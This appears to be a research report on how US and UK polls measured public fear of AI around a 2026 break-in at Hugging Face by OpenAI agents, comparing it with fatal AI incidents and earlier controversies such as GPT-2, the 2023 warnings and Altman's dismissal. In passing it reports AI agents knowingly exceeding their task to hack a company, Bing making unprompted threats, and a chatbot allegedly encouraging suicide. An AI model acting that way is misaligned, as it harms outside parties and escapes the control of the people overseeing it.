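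YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the repeated poll question that comes closest to measuring fear of catastrophe. The share of liberals who worried that AI might wipe out humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The large rise among liberals could have happened at any point in those three years, so these figures don't show whether it followed the 2026 incidents.

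| Pollster | Answer | Earlier result | Later result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Both before the news |
| McClain and Park, for Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 people) | Both before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026; 1,330 people) | 39% (June 16–July 19; 1,320 people; ±3.5 points) | Almost entirely before |
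| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (same survey) | 61% (same survey) | Almost entirely before |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024; 4,767 people) | 30% (July 5–August 1, 2026; 5,154 people; not a random sample) | Later survey overlaps the news |
| YouGov | Do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% (May 29–June 1, 2026; 1,604 people) | 73% (July 25–27; 1,559 people; ±3.3 points) | Before and after |
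| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Before and after |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives (2023) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September 2026) | Before and after, three years apart |

YouGov's May and September totals are not directly comparable, although the September headline, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), sounds like evidence that the incidents had an effect. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters for the September poll, whereas the May poll covered 1,549 adult citizens, registered or not (±3.5 points). People who register to vote differ from those who don't, so comparing the totals would mix a change in opinion with a change in who was answering. YouGov could fix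 this by recalculating the May results for registered voters alone.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The article doesn't say when the interviews took place, so the rise can't show whether opinion changed after July. The rise also brought the share back to within one point of the 40% Gallup recorded in 2023.

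### Which dangers people had in mind

The break-in is mainly evidence about AI systems acting on their own. In September, after two months of news about such systems, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it on their own. Fifty-two percent said people and 33% said agents. Without an earlier result, we can't tell whether the share more worried about agents had grown.

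In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, but that figure doesn't measure fear of rogue AI. Only about half of those adults (38% of all adults) were very concerned, and some may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments armed with AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, the fear that the break-in should have affected most. CBS News had also polled 2,064 adults in May (±2.7 points), but its report on that poll, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), covered jobs, government policy and companies' motives, and gives no figure for this fear to compare with September's.

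Fears about jobs were widespread well before July. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and Verasight's figure was 72% just before the break-in became public. The sharpest change Annenberg measured was in opposition to building a data centre nearby, which rose by 12 points in about four months, while expectations of AI's overall impact barely moved.

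### Concern without priority

In September, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It is easy to agree when a pollster raises the subject, and people who agree won't necessarily vote on the issue.

The best measure of how much AI matters to voters is still the poll for the magazine *The Argument*, taken about six weeks before the break-in. Only 6% of voters named AI as a top issue, although far more expected it to cause extinction. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion, where polls had barely shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the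 United States, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would move AI up voters' list of priorities.

If they are right, the break-in should have changed few people's priorities, because hardly anyone outside the two companies felt its effects. Or it might have given voters the kind of real example they had lacked. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ranking question since July, so we can't tell from the polls which happened.

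### Other explanations for a rise

Even where worry did rise, several things other than the incidents could have caused it, and fear of job losses is probably the strongest candidate. YouGov's analysis of the May poll found that 74% of Americans who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried about such jobs at all. That doesn't prove that job fears cause the pessimism, since a gloomy person may give gloomy answers to both questions. But the timing and the age pattern are consistent with that explanation. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs rose by 13.

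Data centres could also increase general dislike of AI, partly by raising the price of power. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improved, and another 24% named blackouts. Job loss came third, at 21%. Part of a rise in general concern about AI could therefore come from people worried about their electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

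Cyberattacks by criminals who use AI are harder to separate from the break-in, because both involve AI and hacking. These attacks should mainly raise fear of misuse, but someone who remembers only that "AI hacked a company" may not distinguish them from the break-in. A pollster would have to ask respondents who or what they thought was in control.

Rapid progress could frighten people without any incident. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. More capable systems also make warnings from industry insiders more believable. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI's risks, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". But the break-in gave people who already wanted to warn the public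 a new example, so the incident might account for part of the warnings' effect.

Party politics is the explanation that best fits YouGov's figures on fear that AI will end humanity. Rutgers found a similar split on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Americans may increasingly associate AI with the Trump administration, though neither pollster tested this. An alarming event could still have contributed if liberals heard more about it or took it more seriously, but a break-in alone doesn't explain why conservatives' fear of extinction didn't change.

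The Rutgers result also shows that opinion can shift within groups while the total stays flat. Overall confidence in AI remained at 46% while the two parties moved more than ten points in opposite directions. The break-in could likewise have alarmed some groups while others grew calmer for unrelated reasons, and Quinnipiac's national figure on harm would not show this.

### How large a change the polls could have missed

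The margin of error on a change between two separate polls is larger than the margin on either one. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Two polls with margins of about 3.4 points each, roughly what YouGov reports, give a margin of 4.8 points on the change. The two-point fall in distrust of AI's ethics is therefore compatible with anything from a real fall of about seven points to a real rise of about three. The data make a large immediate jump in that kind of distrust unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one. Two such polls would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about seven points.

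For national opinion to shift that much, the news would have to affect the people who heard it very strongly. Suppose 40% of adults knew about the break-in and it made one in ten of them newly afraid of AI. The national figure would rise by only four points, which most of these polls would probably miss. Nobody seems to have published a national estimate of how many Americans had heard of the break-in, but most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not.

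Asking people whether they have heard of the break-in would help, but comparing those who have with those who haven't isn't enough, because people who follow AI news closely may have been more or less worried to begin with. Re-interviewing the same people largely avoids this problem and gives a more precise estimate of change. Annenberg's margin of error for the change in the share who expected AI to have a negative impact was 4.8 points when it compared its two full samples, and 3.7 points when it tracked the 1,241 people who had answered both times. If Annenberg re-interviewed those people now, it could see whether those who knew of the break-in had changed their minds more than those who didn't.

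Annenberg doesn't ask about extinction, though, and it can no longer collect answers from before July. The most useful baseline for that fear is probably *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 voters, in which 27% thought extinction was likely. A repeat of the same size could detect a change of about four points, and repeating the ranking question would show whether AI had moved up voters' list of priorities.

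## Do AI failures that kill people raise more fear of catastrophe?

Deaths involving AI have made people afraid of a product, angry at a company or opposed to a particular use, but there is little sign that they made a catastrophe seem more likely. This limited evidence suggests that people don't judge the risk of extinction by the damage AI has already done. If they did, fatal failures should frighten them more than a break-in that injured nobody.

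No pollster seems to have asked about catastrophe shortly before and after any of the four cases below. The closest substitute is Pew's measure of general concern about AI, which barely changed between its 2025 survey and June 2026. Three of the four cases became news in that period.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking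 once a crash was unavoidable, and had turned off Volvo's own automatic braking. That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to brake, but she was looking down towards a phone until about a second before impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. An Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving one person alone in the car.

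Arizona's governor banned Uber's tests, and other companies slowed their plans for driverless taxis. Uber re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars, and that Arizona review test plans before issuing permits. All of these measures were about cars rather than AI in general.

Of the four cases, only this one has a useful series of polls. AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

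| Survey | Afraid to ride | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Old |
| December 2017 | 63% | Old |
| April 2018 | 73% | Old |
| January 2019 | 71% | Old |
| 2021 | 54% | New |
| 2022 | 55% | New |
| January 2023 | 68% | New |
| January 2025 | About 60% | New |

Fear rose ten percentage points in the four months around the crash. If the samples were about as large as the 1,008 people AAA interviewed in 2019, chance alone would rarely produce a change that big. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported the steepest rise among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

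But the crash may not explain the whole rise in fear. Korosec's (2018) *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* noted that fear had dropped 15 points during 2017, so some of the rise may have been a return to the usual level. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* also pointed to a second death that March, in a Tesla running on its Autopilot system.

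Fear stayed at the higher level until at least January 2019, when AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reported that attitudes had "not rebounded". Later changes are hard to judge because, according to Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, AAA warns that its results from 2021 onwards aren't comparable with earlier ones. The share who said they were afraid fell to 54% in 2021, but Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021) reported that another 32% were unsure, compared with 7% in April 2018. Leaving out the unsure, just under 80% were afraid both times. This correction is rough, but it makes the apparent fall poor evidence that people had got over the crash.

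Drivers mostly feared a faulty product. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation. Comfort with robotaxis declined over those years, although *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans might have been warming to self-driving cars by October 2026. None of these surveys asked about AI outside vehicles, so they could not show whether the Tempe crash made anyone more worried about AI in general.

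### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to do it. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the product to market (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

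*Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of many such cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 of them be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In late 2026 it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

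The suits describe a dangerous product and a careless company. The Raines are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their claims resemble the ones that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

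On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. It introduced parental controls a month later. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* later described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators had introduced the bill before Raine died, so his case did not prompt it, though it may have helped the bill pass.

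### The strike on Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, the software company Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November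 26, so outsiders can't tell what it has changed as a result.

The best evidence of the public's reaction is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers to open-ended questions between March 23 and April 3. In one question, they were told that the military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. Support was the most common response, although answers to a general question about AI in war had been more sceptical. The question didn't mention the school, but the most powerful objections cited it as proof that AI targeting was already failing. These people objected to a use of AI, while many others had heard about a system that helped the military find targets quickly and approved of it.

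### The Grok images

AI can harm many people without physically injuring them. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children, according to a question Slingshot Strategies put to the same 1,087 people. Their answers were the most viscerally negative in the poll. Outrage was the most common response, at 34%, and people on both sides of the usual political divisions expressed it.

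Another 13% had not heard of the incident. The true share may be higher, because the question asked how people felt rather than whether they already knew, and some who were hearing of it for the first time may have given their reaction to the news. Some people apparently don't hear about an incident even when the harm is very widespread.

Many respondents blamed Musk personally and wanted the conduct to be a crime. The wording encouraged this by calling Grok "Elon Musk's artificial intelligence chatbot". Still, they were angry at Musk and at what Grok had made, and the remedy that followed was equally specific. In January 2026 Musk's social network X, where Grok had posted the images, announced that it would stop the chatbot from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

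The poll also asked how people felt about AI in general. Only weeks after the war in Iran began, their most common worries were weak regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few said that even the people building AI don't seem to control it.

### Why the fear stays specific

Three things could explain why these cases differ from the low-harm incidents that people cite as signs of catastrophe. The harm may be familiar, people may blame a person or company rather than the AI, or the event may not suggest a machine acting against its makers' wishes. The table compares the four cases with two low-harm incidents.

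| Case | Familiar kind of harm | Main target of blame | Machine seemed to defy its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Road death | The operator and Uber | No |
| Deaths after ChatGPT use | Dangerous product | OpenAI | Arguably |
| Minab strike | Bombing of civilians | Disputed | No |
| Grok images | Sexual abuse images | Musk | No |
| Tay | Abusive posts | Twitter users and Microsoft | Hardly |
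| Hugging Face break-in | Hacking | OpenAI and its agents | Yes |

Familiarity clearly affects what happens after a death. Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases are applying "traditional product liability theories to a new technology", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, collected fatal and near-fatal incidents from three databases and found that reports on self-driving cars were mainly about safety and liability. He also reviewed 84 academic papers on AI, ethics and death, and classed only three as being about existential risk, two of them loosely. (His search would have missed papers that use other terms, and academics aren't the public.)

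But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Hacking is familiar too, yet the Hugging Face break-in made some people worry about extinction. Fear of self-driving cars also rose after the Tempe crash, despite a century of road deaths. Familiarity with a harm may direct people's fear towards a product more than it reduces that fear.

The argument about blame has some support in research cited by Tuovinen, which found that people are more likely to blame the driver than the car after an accident. The argument is hard to test in the Tempe case because the NTSB didn't publish its conclusions until November 2019 and Vasquez didn't plead guilty until 2023, too late for AAA's 2018 and 2019 surveys to measure whether either event calmed people down. Blaming a company doesn't rule out fear of the machine, since the Hugging Face break-in led to both.

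Fear of catastrophe tracks apparent defiance most closely in these cases. Uber's car failed to recognize what was in front of it, and Grok mostly produced what its users asked for. If AI helped select the school in Minab, the reports suggest that people had given it old information and trusted the result. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knowingly exceeded their task. Similarly, Tay mostly repeated its users, while Bing made unprompted threats that started an argument about catastrophe.

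The ChatGPT deaths are harder to classify. If the allegations are true, the chatbot encouraged a boy to kill himself although OpenAI had tried to prevent such conversations. Tuovinen lists similar cases, including a chatbot that suggested a teenager kill his parents and one that encouraged a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Someone worried about losing control of AI could reasonably find these more troubling than a laboratory test. In their lawsuits, however, the families attribute the deaths to OpenAI's decisions, which a court can punish. Arguing that nobody could have controlled the model would help the defence. So whether an event seems to show a loss of control depends partly on who is describing it and what they need to prove.

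### The limits of four hand-picked cases

The comparison can't establish that defiance causes the fear. All four harmful cases involve a familiar kind of harm, most have an obvious person or company to blame, and only the ChatGPT deaths involve anything close to defiance. Because these features appear together, any of them could explain the difference in fear, as could differences in publicity, politics or the kind of victim. The Grok images killed nobody, so they aren't evidence of how people react to deaths.

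The low-harm incidents are an even more biased selection, because people who argue about catastrophe tend to cite the ones that seem to show machines out of control. A random sample from the AI Incident Database would be less biased, but CSET warns that the database relies on journalism and over-represents incidents that grab attention.

CSET also found that the harm AI systems have caused so far is only weakly related to how capable they are. That suggests a fourth explanation. People who expect a catastrophe are mostly thinking about systems far more capable than a 2018 test car, so they may consider its failure irrelevant, regardless of how many people it killed.

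None of these events clearly involved a machine that killed someone by defying its makers, which would be the most informative case. The reported use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya, allegedly the first attack on people by a fully autonomous weapon, doesn't qualify because such weapons are designed to attack people. Until a real case occurs, only experiments with invented news stories could separate the effect of a death from the effect of disobedience, by varying each independently.

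## How do these incidents compare with earlier AI safety controversies in reach and durability?

Several AI safety controversies began with a warning or a company's decision, although no AI system had misbehaved. In 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2. In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed two public warnings about AI, and OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. These cases help test whether incidents affect public opinion more than other events do. If an open letter can reach as many people as the Hugging Face break-in did, and hold their attention as long, publicity may matter more than the AI system's behavior.

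### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word of a text and could continue almost any opening in fluent English. In the company's best-known example, it wrote a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters.

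Journalists described GPT-2 in headlines as too dangerous to make public. Some researchers, including Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and complained that outsiders couldn't check its claims. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. By then two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy. OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Sceptics took this as proof that the company had exaggerated the danger, but it isn't conclusive, since a well-made fake is hard to detect and the delay may have deterred some people from misusing the model.

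In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was also one of the researchers who created GPT-2.

The case for restricting Mythos Preview was stronger, because outsiders could compare its abilities with those of earlier models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding them. Anthropic therefore had a measurable reason for caution, though a seven-month lead is less dramatic than some of the talk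 suggested.

The restriction kept this level of ability from the public for about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had taken almost nine months to release all of GPT-2.

The companies behind GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were mainly afraid of what people might do with the models. Neither model became controversial for acting against instructions, so these cases are better comparisons for the publicity around Hugging Face than for the fear of losing control of AI.

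### Two warnings in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of more powerful systems (quoted in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, 2025). If the labs wouldn't agree, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 30,000, but no major lab announced a pause.

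The second warning came on May 30 from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, fewer than the pause letter had, but the Center for AI Safety stressed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that they included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Leaders of AI companies could sign this statement more easily because it didn't call for any particular action.

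Observers disagreed about how much of a stir the statement made. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed British newspapers and thought that it had caused a commotion. CNN (2023) complained that most news organisations had treated it as "just another headline". Both could be right, because by Nerlich's account British newspapers had been printing warnings from Stephen Hawking, Musk and others since 2014, so another warning was familiar even if this one had unusual signatories.

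Two polls by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, allow a rough before-and-after comparison of worry about AI around the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It polled 2,444 people on April 14, a few weeks after the pause letter, and 2,407 on June 2 and 3, days after the extinction statement. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had about a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no difference.

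During those seven weeks, Geoffrey Hinton also left Google so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. The run of expert warnings therefore seems to have barely changed everyday worry about AI. Polls taken around the Hugging Face break-in also show no clear jump. This test can't detect slower effects, and worry about AI in daily life isn't the same as fear of extinction.

People were much more willing to agree with the statement than to worry. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, respondents gave a median answer of 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%.

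### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and within five days he returned under a mostly new board.

The best available evidence suggests that OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman mostly for reasons other than safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so it isn't conclusive. Many people had assumed that the directors were trying to stop something dangerous, because a nonprofit with a mission to make AI benefit humanity legally controlled OpenAI, some directors had ties to the AI safety movement, and Reuters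 reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery.

The unexplained dismissal could still raise fear. Kasperson and colleagues included an official's resignation on grounds of conscience among events with high signal value, because it suggests that managers are hiding something, and an unexplained dismissal can suggest the same. In a poll on November 29 and 30, described in the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, most Americans surveyed thought the affair increased the need for regulation. The institute campaigns for caution about AI, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion. The poll also measured how people interpreted the affair when asked about it, not how many had already noticed it.

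### How many people each event reached

News volume should be the easiest measure of reach, and the most suitable source is GDELT, which indexes online news worldwide. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used it to collect English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes Sydney, both warnings of 2023 and Altman's dismissal. Of 16,312 articles that described AI's negative effects, 7.24% (roughly 1,200) mentioned existential risks, and about half covered harms to society such as job losses and political deception.

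Catastrophe was therefore a small part of the news about AI's dangers even in the years of the open letters. This was probably also true outside the English-language press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly.

These figures can't be used to rank the events, because Allaham and colleagues counted types of risk, not individual stories. Their sample starts after GPT-2 and ends before the 2026 incidents. It is also skewed towards free news sites, because they could retrieve the text of only about 26% of the articles they wanted, largely due to paywalls and missing pages. In a similar project, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they retrieved 17.5%.

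Nobody seems to have published a fair count of the coverage each event received. That would require searching GDELT for each event over the same number of days and dividing the results by all AI coverage in that period, since there was far more AI news in 2026 than in 2019.

No published comparison of search interest seems to cover these events. The obvious source is Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak, but searches for the names involved don't necessarily reflect interest in the incidents. Many developers search for "Hugging Face" to reach the company's website, and people search for Altman for many reasons.

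Survey recall would be the best measure of the three, preferably with an invented event on the list to catch people who claim to remember everything. Pollsters don't seem to have run such a survey either. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 US adults were unfamiliar with Altman in April 2026. Presumably at least that many couldn't have described his dismissal, but knowing his name doesn't show recall of it, since plenty of people know him from ChatGPT. For Hugging Face, the only hint still comes from the focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), where most participants hadn't heard of the break-in.

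Polls about the pause letter's demands are a poor measure of how many people had heard of the letter, because the pollster explains the proposal. AI Impacts collected several 2023 polls on pausing some AI research, and support ranged from 49% to 80%. In one YouGov poll, 56% supported a six-month pause, 20% opposed it and the rest took neither side. In another, 80% supported it and 19% opposed it. Much of the difference in support probably comes from how easily people could avoid answering.

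The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has repeatedly surveyed whether Americans think of AI as such a risk without prompting. It asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. According to its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who included AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The share rose by only three points in the year that included the extinction statement and Altman's dismissal, which could easily be chance with samples of 300. The larger rise since then is less likely to be chance, but no single event obviously explains it. The organisation calls its method rough, and it has an interest in the numbers going up.

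### How long each event lasted

Durability is easier to trace than reach because laws, company rules and official speeches have dates. No archive counts monthly coverage of all six events, so the table uses announcements and official records to show how long each event kept producing major new developments. This method favours events with built-in follow-ups, such as a staged release or a lawsuit. It also puts the Hugging Face story at a disadvantage because that story is less than five months old.

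| Event | Major new developments | Law, policy or practice that refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | OpenAI's staged release |
| Pause letter | March to September 2023, when the proposed six months ended | Members of the European Parliament cited it when they called for a summit on AI |
| Extinction statement | May to September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address |
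| Altman's dismissal | November 2023 to March 2024 | A new OpenAI board and an outside review |
| Mythos Preview | April to June 2026 | Project Glasswing and restricted access |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 onwards | OpenAI's monitoring rules and California's lawsuit |

The open letters became part of political debate, while the break-in changed how a company tests its models. People can quote a warning for years as a statement of their position. An incident can lead to repairs and lawsuits, but its details may stop mattering once the fault is fixed.

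Researchers were still using the wording of the extinction statement in surveys three years after CNN had worried that nobody was listening. Pollsters for the AI Policy Institute used it in July 2023, when 70% of voters agreed, and a student association used it in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used it with 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, 93% agreed to some degree, and afterwards 96% did. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, so these numbers don't form a trend.

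Political effects can fade as well. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The extinction statement may have helped bring about these British efforts, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic a week before it came out. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

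### Three theories of public attention

The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why public interest in a problem tends to fade before anyone has solved it. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they are confident that society can fix it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and who would have to pay.
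4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began, partly because the institutions set up to deal with it survive.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. The first two conditions fit AI fairly well, since most people have suffered no serious harm from it and more than a billion use it. The third fits less well because stories about machines that disobey are entertaining, which may help them return to the news, though entertaining stories don't necessarily create political pressure.

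Signs of the third stage appeared within days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described lab employees who wanted a slower pace but accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimated that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, and might speed it up if the talent and money moved to a rival. Once people see the problem that way, the solution is an international agreement, and reaching one is much harder than fixing a test environment.

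In research on focusing events, Birkland found that earthquakes led to more organised policy debate than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers were already pressing for earthquake policy. An event can therefore have more effect than an equally dramatic one if somebody is ready to use it. Many people were ready to use the Hugging Face break-in, including campaigners for a ban, sponsors of a shutdown law and an industry alliance that wanted more open models. They wanted different things, so the attention didn't all support one policy.

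John Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a change in politics makes action possible, and somebody has to connect a proposal to that problem or change before the window closes. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly argues that AI incidents can help because governments are bad at acting on abstract future risks, and an incident lets officials respond to a failure that has already happened.

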